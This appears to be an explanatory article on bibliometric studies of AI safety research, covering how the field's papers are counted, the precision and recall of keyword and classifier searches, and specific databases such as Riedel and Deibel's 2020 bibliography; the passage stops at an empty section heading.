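# Bibliometric studies of the AI safety literature

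## What is being counted, and how counting works

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of published literature. *Bibliometrics*, a reference page from the engineering association IEEE, places it within scientometrics, the quantitative study of science as a whole. Scientometrics also covers research funding and the scientific workforce, while bibliometrics covers only documents and the links between them. It uses their metadata: titles, authors, employers, dates, keywords and reference lists. One person with a laptop can process a hundred thousand papers this way because nobody has to read them, but not reading them is also the method's weakness. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of a neighbouring topic, warns that bibliometrics gives no insight into what articles are about, and follows its statistics with a close reading of the most cited works.

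AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing unintended or large-scale harm. Since about 2020, several groups have tried to measure the field: how many papers there are, how fast their number is growing, who writes them and where. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) noted early on, in *AI safety*, that the field had been surveyed but not studied quantitatively, and they expected numbers to show emerging trends and gaps in knowledge.

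Donors have the most practical use for such figures. Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* collected papers on the safety of transformative AI (TAI, roughly AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did), and its first listed aim was to help potential donors assess the organisations working on it. Governments are now donors too, and AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, runs a grant programme for alignment research that has grown to £27 million and named its first 60 grant holders. Officials with no money to give still need some picture of the field, and MIT researchers who catalogue AI risks say this is hard to get because academic papers, technical reports and overlapping frameworks are so scattered. Newcomers have the same trouble, which Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, attribute to researchers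 sharing ideas through whatever medium is fastest.

### Where safety research appears

A count of seismology papers could start from the journals that seismologists publish in, but AI safety has no journal that covers the whole field and no category of its own in any major repository. The field's boundary is also unsettled, as the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks AI research, points out.

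Much of the work goes first to arXiv, a public server for preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed and sometimes never are. Authors file each paper under subject categories. *Computer Science*, arXiv's listing for that subject, has forty categories and none for safety, and the full *Category Taxonomy*, which also covers economics, mathematics and physics, has none either. A safety paper may be filed under machine learning, whose description mentions robustness, explanation and fairness, or under computers and society, which includes computer ethics and public policy. A paper on tricking a chatbot could reasonably go under cryptography and security, or under computation and language. Kirchner and colleagues report that most alignment papers on arXiv are in the general artificial intelligence section, but a search limited to that section would miss the rest and would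 also return papers on theorem provers and expert systems.

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences such as NeurIPS, where reviewers accept or reject full papers on a fixed schedule. Jess Riedel, one of the two compilers of the donor database, is now launching the Alignment Journal with Dan MacKinlay, and they compare the existing venues in their case for it. Their criticisms need some discounting because they are promoting a rival venue. In their view, conferences carry strong safety work, but they favour short-term gains in capability, draw on a restricted and hurried pool of reviewers, and often have no room for research outside computer science. Workshops, the smaller meetings that often run alongside a conference, filter papers poorly and provide no formal publication, so a count of conference proceedings can miss their papers. Traditional journals accept work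 in philosophy, mathematics and politics, but they are slow, expensive and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature.

The new Alignment Journal does not solve the counting problem. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October 2026 that the journal was open for submissions, and its home page that month listed four papers under review and none in print. Its scope is also narrow. The editors want theoretical or otherwise principled work, reject benchmark papers without review, and for now are unlikely to consider papers on ethics, governance or the effects of AI on society. They also require authors to post every submission on a preprint server first, so nearly every article the journal publishes will exist in at least two places.

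Much alignment research never appears in a journal or at a conference. It is posted on the Alignment Forum, a curated public site that opened in 2018, and on LessWrong, the larger forum whose team runs it. According to the Alignment Forum's page *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, as of about 2021 some 50 to 100 members could post directly, and everyone else's submissions had to pass a check first. The founders thought that immediate publication and voting by readers could do much of what peer review does, and they hoped the site would become "the archive and library of the field". The two forums share a database, and members can promote a LessWrong post to the Alignment Forum, so a count of both without removing duplicates would include the same post twice. Kirchner and colleagues tried to gather everything, and also included personal blogs, books, wikis, a newsletter, and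 transcripts of talks and interviews.

Company websites are even harder to sort. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Safety* page listed, one after the other, a new tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, the launch of a cybersecurity model, and a community safety report with new protections for teenagers. It is unclear which of these is research. Companies also publish system cards, long documents describing the tests they ran on a new model and the risks they found. Some contain more experiments than a typical conference paper, but no journal has reviewed them.

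### Alignment, safety and ethics

Alignment research is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. AISI calls alignment a crucial subset of a wider challenge, and describes it as the problem of how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight. AI ethics research deals with fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms AI already causes.

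People in the field use "alignment" and "AI safety" loosely. Kirchner and colleagues use "alignment" for the whole field, including how governments should coordinate, but a reader commenting on the journal announcement *An alignment journal coming soon* objected that much theoretical work on AI safety is not about alignment at all.

The border between safety and ethics is more disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers a simple definition, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. That definition would include a study of biased hiring software. The paper claims that many safety researchers would accept the definition, but that in practice they often treat research on certain harms as marginal or as part of another field. The boundary affects which research gets priority and whose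 concerns institutions hear. It also affects bibliometric counts, because a study that includes fairness research measures a different literature from one that excludes it, even if both call that literature "AI safety."

### The four choices

Anyone who counts this literature has to choose a definition, a corpus (the set of documents to search), a method for selecting documents from it, and a unit of counting.

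Some definitions of AI safety work go by topic and others by motive. Riedel and Deibel admitted only work that was motivated by the safety of transformative AI (TAI) and had something of substance to offer on it. In the comments under their Effective Altruism Forum post, *TAI safety bibliographic database*, one of the compilers called some papers by Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, very borderline because they would probably have existed even if nobody did research for the sake of TAI safety. The compiler was not questioning their quality. A definition by topic would include such papers without discussion. The motive test is closer to what a donor wants to know, but it is much harder to apply, since authors seldom state their motives in abstracts and a computer program has little else to go on.

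A study can only select documents that its corpus contains. Many studies use a bibliographic database, usually Scopus, OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar, which indexes scholarly works with their authors, affiliations and citations. These databases work best with documents that have standard identifiers, which is why the Alignment Journal's founders promised DOIs (permanent codes for articles) and equivalent identifiers for researchers. Forum posts usually have neither.

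Researchers can select papers by reading titles one at a time, searching for keywords, or using a classifier, a program that labels each document as safety research or not. They can also use snowballing, which means following citations from a list of known papers to find more. Keyword searches take little effort, but they make predictable errors. A search for "alignment" also returns papers on comparing DNA sequences and on machine translation, while a search for "safety" may miss a paper about robots that exploit badly written reward functions.

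The remaining choice is what to count as one item. Riedel and Deibel count any written piece of research, whether an article, a book, a thesis or a blog post, although they leave blog posts out of their main statistics. Anyone counting must also decide whether a preprint and its later journal version are one item or two, and which year the item belongs to. Riedel and Deibel date a preprint by its first appearance, then change the date once a journal publishes it. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper by Levinstein and Soares, had circulated since at least 2017 but counts towards 2020, when a journal published it. Under this rule, the total for a past year can shrink as its preprints are published in journals, and the latest year looks busier than it was.

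### Precision and recall

Every selection method includes some documents that aren't safety research and misses some that are. Precision is the fraction of the selected documents that are safety research, and recall is the fraction of all safety research that the method selects.

Suppose a corpus holds 10,000 AI papers, and careful readers would agree that 100 of them are safety research. A program labels 80 papers as safety research, and 60 of those labels are correct. Its precision is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Its recall is 60 out of 100, or 60%. A study that used this program would report 80 papers, wrongly including 20 and missing 40. If the researchers know both measures, they can correct the total, since 80 × 0.75 ÷ 0.60 = 100, but they still cannot tell which 40 papers are missing.

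Suppose the same program is run on a corpus ten times larger that contains no more safety research. It wrongly labelled 20 of the 9,900 irrelevant papers in the first corpus, so at the same rate it will wrongly label about 200 of the 99,900 in the larger one. Recall stays at 60%, but precision falls from 75% to about 23%. Because safety research is a small part of AI research, even a very low error rate can leave the count made up mostly of irrelevant papers. Precision measured on one corpus is therefore a poor guide to precision on another.

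Recall is harder to measure than precision, which only requires reading the 80 labelled papers. Measuring recall requires looking for safety research among the 9,920 papers that the program passed over, and a random sample of 500 from the whole corpus would contain only about five safety papers. Both measures also depend on the readers' judgement of what counts as safety research, so a program can score well under one definition and badly under another.

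Growth rates are more reliable than totals if the program's error rates stay constant from year to year, but they may not. Suppose the field produces 100 papers every year and precision stays at 75%, while recall rises from 45% to 60% because authors start using the words the program looks for. The reported count then grows by a third, from 60 papers to 80, entirely because of the change in vocabulary.

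### Dividing the credit

Papers often have authors from several institutions, so a study that compares institutions needs a rule for dividing the credit. Under fractional counting, each institution gets credit in proportion to its number of authors. If a paper has two authors from a company, one from a university and one from a nonprofit, the company gets half a paper and the university and the nonprofit get a quarter each.

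Whole counting gives each of the three organisations a full paper, so one paper counts as three when the institutions' totals are added together. Riedel and Deibel split each item equally among the organisations, whatever the number of authors, so here each would get a third. The company's credit for the same paper is therefore one, a half or a third, depending on the rule. Riedel and Deibel generally link a paper to an organisation if an author lists it as an affiliation or if the paper acknowledges funding from it. A nonprofit that funds other people's research therefore gets credit for that research, but would get none if only affiliations counted.

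### Citation links and co-authorship links

Studies of which groups work together or read each other draw networks with two kinds of links. A citation link runs from one paper to an earlier one. IEEE's *Citation analysis* treats it as a signal that the later work builds on the earlier work or acknowledges it. The people who wrote the two papers may never have met, and some citations express disagreement. Citations accumulate for years, so older papers have had more time to collect them, and a paper from last month has almost none. Researchers use these links to find citation clusters, which are groups of papers that cite one another more than they cite outsiders.

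A co-authorship link joins two people who wrote a paper together. It has no direction, is complete on the day the paper appears, and is evidence that the two collaborated. If Ana and Ben write a paper that cites one by Chen, there is a co-authorship link between Ana and Ben and a citation link from their paper to Chen's. The citation link doesn't show that Chen has heard of either of them.

Large teams distort co-authorship networks. Every pair of authors on a paper gets a link, so a paper with sixty authors creates 1,770 links (60 × 59 ÷ 2), while a single-author paper creates none, however widely it is read.

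## Bibliographies built by hand

The compilers of a hand-built bibliography judge every candidate paper themselves, so few irrelevant papers get in. Their recall is weak because they find candidates mostly through people and organisations they already know. Between 2020 and 2026, software took over much of the reading, but recall remained weak.

### Riedel and Deibel's database

Riedel and Deibel released their database on 22 December 2020, and Riedel described it as "a personal side project". They sorted more than 1,500 items and included about 930, but attempted near-complete coverage only for a core of about 360. The core items dated from 2016 or later, had a traditional format such as an article, book, report or manuscript, and came from 17 organisations that worked at least partly on the safety of transformative AI. These organisations ranged from DeepMind and OpenAI to Ought, a small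 nonprofit. The other 570 or so items were older works, blog posts and papers from elsewhere, which the compilers added when they happened to find them. Most of their published statistics cover only the core.

To find papers, they emailed the organisations and asked for lists of publications, and almost all replied. They also went through review articles and reading lists, including Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, Victoria Krakovna's resource page and a yearly survey by a forum author who writes as Larks.

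The compilers adopted their motive test because, they wrote, there were "far too many papers that are merely relevant to safety". Most work on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a model fail) did not pass the test, nor did articles about self-driving cars, but articles on the foundations of decision theory generally did. A paper did not have to mention transformative AI, because Riedel wanted to find researchers at institutions where the subject "would be considered too weird". The other criteria were looser. The work had to be aimed at researchers and meet a low standard of seriousness, which any paper that arXiv would accept met automatically. It did not have to be peer reviewed.

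Other people find this test hard to apply. In *RAFT*, Alex, Lifland and colleagues (2021), including Riedel, assembled 11 sorting tasks of the sort that researchers hand to assistants. One task was to separate the safety research in this database from the items that Riedel and Deibel had rejected. Crowd workers read the full criteria and 50 labelled examples, then sorted a sample of 100 items, with five workers voting on each. They scored 0.609 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1, averaged here over the two labels. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, scored 0.656. Always guessing the more common label would have scored 0.344.

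It was one of only three tasks on which GPT-3 beat the human workers, and Alex and colleagues attribute this to the expertise in AI safety that the task requires. The score of 0.344 implies that the two labels were almost equally common. The workers therefore had an easier job than anyone who looks for safety papers among all AI papers, where they are rare. A current model would probably do much better than GPT-3. But the "correct" answers are the judgements of two people, who set aside a category for papers they found ambiguous, so the consistency of those judgements limits how well any model or person can score.

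The database also records how often other works had cited each item. Riedel and Deibel collected these counts from Google Scholar with a plugin for the reference manager Zotero, and corrected a couple of cases where the plugin had confused two papers. It returned only undated totals, so they could not tell when each item was cited. They also warned that citation rankings depend heavily on where the field's boundary is drawn. Papers at the edge of the field, on subjects such as interpretability or autonomous vehicles, have wider audiences than papers at its centre, so a single paper that may not belong can top the list.

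### The drop in 2020

When Riedel and Deibel plotted their core papers by year, they found that technical work had fallen sharply in the last year. (They count as technical anything on the design and understanding of transformative AI, and put forecasting, governance and strategy under "meta safety".) The size and even the direction of the change depended on what they included:

| Technical safety items | 2019 | 2020 |
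|---|---|---|
| Traditional formats, the 17 safety organisations | 73 | 50 |
| Traditional formats, all organisations | 92 | 82 |
| With web content such as blog posts added | 125 | 161 |

The first two rows imply that papers from outside the 17 organisations rose from 19 to 32. Output fell at many of the 17, including the four largest contributors: DeepMind, OpenAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Most of the fall was in conference papers.

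This is more surprising because the compilers date a preprint by the year of its formal publication, which should have inflated the count for 2020. Some other factor must have outweighed that bias. The clearest example of the inflation is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which by then kept most of its research private. Apart from some blog posts, all its 2020 items were preprints from several years earlier.

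The obvious explanation is delay in reporting. The compilers could learn of a paper by asking an organisation only after the researcher had told the organisation about it. Finding papers through review articles was no faster, since a review can't cite papers that appeared after it. Riedel and Deibel released their data nine days before the end of 2020, so they had probably not yet heard of many of that year's papers. They thought this effect might be large. But it does not explain why the count of meta safety papers held up, since the compilers found those papers in the same ways.

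They also considered the pandemic, and noticed that conference papers on meta safety had increased. A real move from papers to blog posts would fit the third row of the table, but a blog post is usually a smaller piece of work than a paper, and they admitted that their selection of posts was haphazard. They left the drop unexplained. They also declined to chart the output of individual organisations over time, and advised readers to put less faith in the 2020 figures than in earlier ones. This was right, because a donor comparing two organisations' 2020 totals might have been misled by differences in how promptly each one updated its website.

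### The argument over robustness papers

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, commented on the day of release that the list was tilted towards organisations such as DeepMind and CHAI. He compared two papers from the same year on robustness, meaning how well a model performs on inputs unlike those it trained on. Dan Hendrycks was first author of both. The database included AugMix but left out the other paper, on common corruptions of images. That paper had four times as many citations and would have topped the 2019 list by a wide margin. The main difference Steinhardt could see was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind.

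Steinhardt made the same complaint about verification, which aims to prove mathematically that no small change to an input can alter a model's answer. The database included his paper with Aditi Raghunathan and Percy Liang but lacked two from Zico Kolter's group, one by Eric Wong and one by Jeremy Cohen. He conceded that he was "obviously biased" about some of these people. He worried that the omissions most hurt junior doctoral students, who do much of the good work and belong to no safety organisation.

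Riedel accepted part of this criticism, but thought the bias was towards safety organisations rather than large ones, and if anything towards small safety organisations, because they were the ones that answered email. Riedel had no easy way to track unaffiliated researchers and agreed that this was unfair. Riedel added the papers by Hendrycks, Wong and Cohen, but expected to remove them at the next yearly review because they were too closely tied to near-term concerns.

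Steinhardt then pointed out that about half of the DeepMind papers would also have to be removed, since they covered almost the same topics and some of them followed up Wong's work. Riedel agreed, and said most of them should be. Applied this way, the rule would not favour DeepMind, but the 2020 database still credited DeepMind with robustness papers whose counterparts elsewhere were missing or on probation. This would affect any comparison of organisations based on the database.

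Steinhardt thought that judging papers by motive encourages compilers to rely on an organisation's brand. Riedel replied that "motivated" was a technical term for whether a topic was unusually likely to lead to results on the safety of transformative AI, and did not refer to an author's altruism. Riedel had arrived at this test by elimination. The compilers felt unable to judge a paper's quality, and there were too many relevant papers to include them all. The test also had to admit papers explicitly about transformative AI without excluding those that did not mention it.

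Steinhardt imagined that a small group at MIRI had worked on verification and got little attention from academics. He guessed that its papers would reliably have qualified for the bibliography. In reality, verification had become a busy academic subject, largely because early papers by Wong and Kolter, and separately by Raghunathan and her co-authors, gave others a promising path. Steinhardt asked how the more successful version of the same work could be less relevant. Riedel answered that the imaginary MIRI papers shouldn't qualify either, though they might have slipped in, because MIRI would have explained a connection to transformative AI and a non-expert could mistake the explanation for substance.

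I think Steinhardt has the stronger argument if the aim is to describe the field, because a test that stops counting a topic once outsiders take it up will undercount the research that succeeds. Riedel's rule makes more sense for a donor, who gains little from paying for work that others will do anyway. Riedel was open to admitting notable early papers on looser criteria, but said that a layman could not recognise them from their abstracts.

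Steinhardt also suggested ways to find more papers, such as following citations from important papers and visiting their authors' web pages. Riedel and Deibel had tried both but stopped because they found too few new papers per hour of work.

### Did anyone keep it up?

In August 2021 Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a small nonprofit, released a web app that made the database easier to search and showed the Alignment Newsletter's summaries beside the papers. The app's newest data dated from December 2020. Gooen expected Riedel and Deibel to update the database every several months or so, depending on interest. Readers later asked under both announcements whether an update was coming, apparently without getting an answer. The database's page lists no edition after the first. The yearly review that was supposed to settle the status of the Hendrycks papers seems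 never to have taken place, so the database still reflects Riedel and Deibel's view of the field at the end of 2020.

### A false decline on arXiv

In a paper published in June 2022, Kirchner, Smith and three co-authors used the list as the starting point for a collection of arXiv papers. They added items from Krakovna's resource page, Larks's 2021 survey, the Alignment Newsletter and their own reading. Riedel and Deibel had drawn on earlier versions of the first three sources. Both collections therefore depend largely on what the same few people read, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is complete.

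The newer collection covered informal publications far more thoroughly. Riedel had counted 358 web items in the 2020 database, 106 of them from the Alignment Forum, and had called their selection pretty random. Kirchner and colleagues collected every Alignment Forum post except meetup announcements, a total of 2,138 by March 2022. They also collected 707 alignment papers from arXiv, and their other sources brought the collection to about 6,000 documents.

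They analysed only the forum posts and the arXiv papers, because these were the two largest sources and authors often cross-post or announce other work on the forum. Combined annual output rose from under 20 articles in 2017 to over 400 in 2022. The forum opened only in 2018, as they note, so part of that rise comes from having a new place to publish. Most researchers had written fewer than five items, and six had written more than 60.

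To see what the articles were about, Kirchner and colleagues used SPECTER, a language model that converts a paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers, with similar numbers for papers on similar subjects. They then applied k-means clustering, which places a chosen number of centres among the articles, assigns each article to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its articles, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. They settled on five clusters and named each one based on who had written the most in it.

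| Cluster | Subject | Articles | Most prolific author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, mostly trained by reward | 567 | S. Levine (55) |
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork | 988 | S. Armstrong (154) |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | J. Steinhardt (20) |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | 383 | D. Kokotajlo (21) |
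| Value alignment | Learning and respecting human preferences | 670 | S. Armstrong (54) |

The five clusters add up to 3,201 articles, about 350 more than the 2,845 posts and papers in the list of sources, so the two sets of figures probably come from different versions of the data. Steinhardt leads the tool alignment cluster and Hendrycks is second with 17 papers, so the people whose papers had been in doubt in 2020 were now among the most prolific alignment researchers. Sergey Levine, best known for teaching robots by reinforcement learning, leads the agent alignment cluster with 55 papers. Probably not all of them would have passed Riedel's motive test.

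Theoretical work (foundations, value alignment and governance) appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum, and applied work on agents and tools mostly on arXiv. A count that uses only arXiv would therefore miss more of the theoretical work than of the applied work. Some of this split may reflect the difference between how people write abstracts and how they open blog posts, though. Forum posts often have no abstract, so Kirchner and colleagues gave the model the first two to five paragraphs instead, and they acknowledged that the difference in format biases the result. They also acknowledged that the choice of five clusters was partly subjective.

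For anyone counting papers, the most useful part of Kirchner and colleagues' study is a flaw they suspected in their own data. Their count of alignment papers on arXiv dropped dramatically after 2019, while posts on the forum kept climbing. The arXiv collection combined a list that ended in 2020 with papers they had added by hand, and they had added cautiously to include as few irrelevant papers as possible. For the years up to 2020 they could draw on Riedel and Deibel's correspondence with 17 organisations, but they had no equivalent for later years.

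They tested this suspicion by training a classifier to distinguish the 707 alignment papers from the 1,679 papers that those cited but that were not on the list. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that weighs the 768 numbers and outputs a score between 0 and 100%. They trained it on four-fifths of the papers and tested it on the rest. Its AUC was 0.75, which means that it scores a randomly chosen alignment paper above a randomly chosen one of the other papers 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It also gave low scores to 1,000 papers on quantum physics and high scores to Alignment Forum posts, although it had not been trained on either.

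Next they scored every paper in arXiv's general artificial intelligence section. Most scored near zero, and a smaller group scored near 100%. They set the cutoff at 75% after looking at how forum posts scored and skimming some of the papers. With the 4,621 papers that passed added, the decline disappeared, and the arXiv curve rose about as fast as the forum's.

This is good evidence that the fall was not real, since the collecting method alone would have produced one and a search found the missing papers. The evidence for the new curve is weaker. Kirchner and colleagues describe an AUC of 0.75 as good performance, but it is modest. The true figure may be somewhat better, because some of the cited papers were probably alignment research that the compilers had missed. They give no precision for the 4,621 additions, which outnumber the original papers by more than six to one. If the classifier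 wrongly passed 3% of irrelevant papers and the section grew from 2,000 papers a year to 10,000, false positives would rise from about 60 a year to about 300 with no change in alignment research. Some of the recovered growth could therefore be the growth of AI research in general.

Riedel and Deibel's drop in 2020 looks much the same and may have the same cause, but nobody went back to check. Oddly, it affected only technical work. The final year or so of any hand-compiled list is best ignored unless its compilers returned to it later.

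### The database that Claude read

Riedel and Deibel had found following citation trails too slow, but by 2026 a single person could do it. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* is a forum post by a former quantitative trader who was about a month into learning the field. The trader wanted a searchable index in which an AI system with a particular problem could look up relevant papers and datasets.

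The author used snowballing, with Anthropic's model Claude classifying the papers. Claude was first asked to find as many AI safety papers as it could, along with existing lists of them, which produced about 350 seeds. The next step was to collect every paper that cited at least three seeds, about 8,000 in all. Claude then read, summarized and tagged the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classified as AI safety. The cheaper Sonnet 4.6 did about 70% of this work and Opus 4.6 did the rest. The database holds close to 4,000 papers, more than the seeds and the 3,000 together. Readers can submit missing papers, which may partly explain the difference.

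The post doesn't define AI safety, so Claude decided which papers counted. Riedel and Deibel's criteria fill a page, and people could dispute them line by line, as Steinhardt did. Anyone who disputes Claude's selection would have to infer its criteria from the results. The author says Claude included only papers it was confident about, which should favour precision over recall, but gives no figure for either.

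Claude only judged papers that the seeds had led to. A paper qualifies by citing three seeds, so it is easier for papers to qualify on subjects with many seeds. If 100 of the 350 seeds dealt with interpretability and five with the economics of AI governance, an ordinary interpretability paper would easily cite three, while a governance paper would need to cite most of the five. The database would then make interpretability look much larger than governance, in good part because of the choice of seeds. The author acknowledges that the database "is biased towards the specific starting papers".

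A second distortion arises because a paper can only cite seeds that already exist. Suppose, as an invented example, that a safety paper has a 1% chance of citing each available seed. In early 2021, when perhaps 50 of the seeds exist, the chance that a new paper cites three or more, and so is included, is about 1.4%. In 2026, when all 350 exist, it is about 68%. A field of constant size would therefore seem to have grown almost fiftyfold. The real numbers will differ, but the direction of the error is certain, and the author admits to missing papers from 2020 and 2021 in particular. Growth rates from a forward snowball are therefore too high, whereas those from a hand-built list are too low in the final years.

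Researchers who write systematic reviews in other fields have worked on this problem for years. *Guidelines for the Search Strategy to Update Systematic Literature Reviews* (2020), on software engineering, recommends following citations forward from an earlier review and stresses the need for a seed set that is "as good as possible". One way to improve the set is to choose seeds from varied authors, years and venues, as *The use of controlled vocabularies in requirements engineering activities* (2017) proposes. Another is to start with a keyword search and expand from its results, which *Visualizing a Field of Research* (2019) describes as the more robust strategy. *Systematic Literature Review of Automation and Artificial Intelligence in Usability Issue Detection* (2025) did this with 283 search results, and one round of following references and citations added 126 papers the search had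 missed.

Medical studies have measured how much a snowball search can recover at its best. In *Seed-based information retrieval in networks of research publications*, Sjögårde and Ahlgren (2024) took 3,000 biomedical reviews, used some of the papers in each reference list as seeds, and tested how well different kinds of link led to the rest. Co-citation, where a third paper cites both, worked better than direct citation, where one paper cites the other. Combining these with links between papers that cite the same sources worked better than any one kind alone. They also report an earlier experiment by Belter that started from a few seeds, followed all three kinds of link, and recovered 74% of the studies in 14 published reviews.

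The Claude-read database used only direct citation, and only to add later papers that cite the seeds. It had far more seeds than Belter used, which helps, but its subject is much broader than a medical review's, and much of the literature is outside the citation system. I see no reason to think it includes more than three-quarters of the safety research since 2020, and it may well include much less.

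Readers of the post quickly noticed gaps. One asked about Distill and Transformer Circuits, two websites that publish long interactive articles on interpretability. The author had nothing from Distill and had missed two of the Transformer Circuits papers, but had included most of the others, which were on arXiv. The same reader, who used to work with the Transformer Circuits group, said the arXiv versions had almost no citations. A snowball search that starts from a preprint would miss any paper that cites only the web page. Forum posts were scarce as well, and the author began working on a way to add them, starting from a collection that the volunteer project Stampy maintains under the same name as the one Kirchner and colleagues released. One of its maintainers warned that the public copy was out of date.

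*The Guardrail*, a free website that tracks new safety research, fetches new papers from arXiv every day and has a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, judge them. Because it uses no seed papers, it avoids bias towards a starting list, and papers that nobody has cited yet have the same chance as the rest. Its creator concedes that the model's judgement is imperfect but says that it "catches most things".

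## Keyword searches and citation clusters

Unlike a snowball search, a keyword search doesn't need papers to start from. The researcher writes a search string, runs it in a bibliographic database, downloads the record of every matching document, and counts the records by year, country, journal and author. Mapping software then draws networks from the same records. A keyword map links keywords that appear on the same document, and a co-authorship map can link people or countries. Most bibliometric studies use this method, and nearly all of their results depend on the search string.

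### Thirteen strings

Juric and colleagues ran their searches in January 2020. They defined AI safety broadly to include technical work, ethics and policy, and wrote a separate search string for each topic.

| Topic | What a record had to contain |
|---|---|
| General | "AI safety" or "safe AI" |
| Explainability | "explainable", with "AI", "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence" |
| Interpretability | "interpretable" or "interpretability", with "artificial intelligence" |
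| Adversarial robustness | "adversarial examples" |
| Safe exploration | "safe exploration", with "AI" |
| Distributional shift | "distributional shift" and "artificial intelligence", with "safety" or "generalization" |
| Reward hacking | "AI", with "wireheading", "reward hacking", "reward gaming" or "reward tampering" |
| Interruptibility and corrigibility | either word, with "AI" and "risk" |
| Value alignment | "alignment problem" or "value alignment", with "ethics" and "artificial" |
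| Fairness | "ethics", with "AI" or "algorithmic", and with "fairness", "bias" or "discrimination" |
| Privacy | "privacy", with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" |
| Ethics | "machine ethics", "AI ethics", "good AI" or "friendly AI"; or "existential risk" with "AI"; or "risk" with "superintelligence" |
| Policy | "AI governance" or "AI policy" |

They adjusted the search strings by hand in Scopus until about 90% of a sample of results looked relevant. They call this proportion purity, which is the same as precision. They then ran the strings in Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for documents from 1985 to 2019.

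Research activity rose markedly from 2015, mostly in interpretability and explainability. Ethics papers had been increasing since 2003, but there was hardly any work on policy before 2018. There were very few papers on reward hacking and interruptibility, which Juric and colleagues thought might be partly because some organisations chose not to publish. Their study does not give a total for the whole field.

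Raising the precision of a search string usually lowers its recall, which Juric and colleagues did not measure. Under their rules, a paper on value alignment had to contain the word "ethics", and a paper on corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it) had to contain "risk". Technical papers often use neither word. Juric and colleagues also dropped verifiability as a topic because no string returned mostly relevant papers. Steinhardt found that verification research, a closely related subject, was missing from Riedel and Deibel's database, which was built using a very different method.

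The interpretability string, by contrast, was probably too broad. Decision trees (1,017 documents), fuzzy systems (929) and genetic algorithms (738) were among the most common keywords in its results. *Expert Systems with Applications* published the most technical papers (249), while no ethics journal had more than 32. Juric and colleagues suggest that fuzzy systems are emerging as a complement to deep learning. A simpler explanation is that the string picked up papers by engineers, who have long called fuzzy rules "interpretable". It searched every field of a record, not only the title, abstract and keywords. A purity of 90% does not rule this out, because such papers can count as relevant under a broad enough definition.

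### One string

Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus on 20 June 2025 using only the general string, "AI safety" or "safe AI". They report 608 documents, the earliest from 1995 and 81.58% from 2021 or later. The yearly count rose from 45 in 2022 to 86 in 2023 and 198 in 2024, with another 120 in the first half of 2025. American authors contributed to 37% of the documents and British authors to 19%.

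They drew their maps with VOSviewer, a program for bibliometric networks, and kept only keywords that occurred at least five times. One group of keywords covers ethics, governance and responsible AI, another cybersecurity and adversarial attacks, and a third existential risk, superintelligence and value alignment.

Azmi and colleagues report that computer science accounts for 40% of the publications, but this is its share of all subject labels, and Scopus gives many documents more than one label. Of the 608 documents, 455 (75%) have the computer science label. The list of leading institutions ties the University of Louisville with Oxford at 25 publications, then lists Louisville's engineering school separately with 16. Louisville's Roman Yampolskiy wrote 25 of the documents, so the university's ranking depends largely on one person.

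The search string also returned documents that have little to do with the subject. The twenty most cited include a review of battery management for electric aircraft and a framework for explaining AI systems to their users, which probably matched because its acronym is SAFE-AI. Azmi and colleagues say they removed unrelated documents, but they report 608 documents both before and after that step.

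The omissions from Azmi and colleagues' corpus matter more. Only 74 of its documents date from before 2020, whereas Juric and colleagues, searching the same period with all thirteen strings, found 3,052 documents with the keyword "machine learning" alone. Most of that gap comes from the definition, because researchers who work on adversarial examples or interpretability seldom call their work "AI safety". The most cited document in the corpus has 104 citations, whereas a well-known paper on adversarial examples had more than 6,000 by 2022. Even "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential 2016 paper, is absent from the corpus's twenty most cited documents. It came out as a preprint, and Scopus mostly indexes formal publications.

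A search string this narrow measures how often people use a label, so some of the steep rise after 2022 must come from a change in vocabulary, though the counts can't show how much. Azmi and colleagues credit a 1995 article, "Safe AI—is this possible?", with starting the field, but the next document in their corpus is from 2011.

### How well can keywords do?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University that runs ETO, has tested a keyword search for AI research as a whole. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) used 104 English and 35 Chinese terms that CSET had compiled by hand. The search found 50% of about 88,000 papers from leading AI conferences, nearly all of which a good method should recognise as AI research. On arXiv, it found 62% of the papers that authors and editors had filed under AI subjects, and 79%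 of the papers it returned were filed under those subjects.

The 50% figure somewhat understates how well keyword searches work, since the conference papers include some that are barely about AI, such as a study of an anonymous online marketplace. The test also didn't cover safety research specifically. Still, the result is a reason for caution about searches that use only two phrases, since CSET's analysts used more than a hundred. Schoeberl and colleagues also point out that the terms most associated with AI in 2022 differ from those of 2012, so a fixed list will suit some years better than others. In *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) also criticize keyword lists for becoming outdated.

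Schoeberl and colleagues also tried citation clusters, and these found 76% of the conference papers.

### Building clusters from citations

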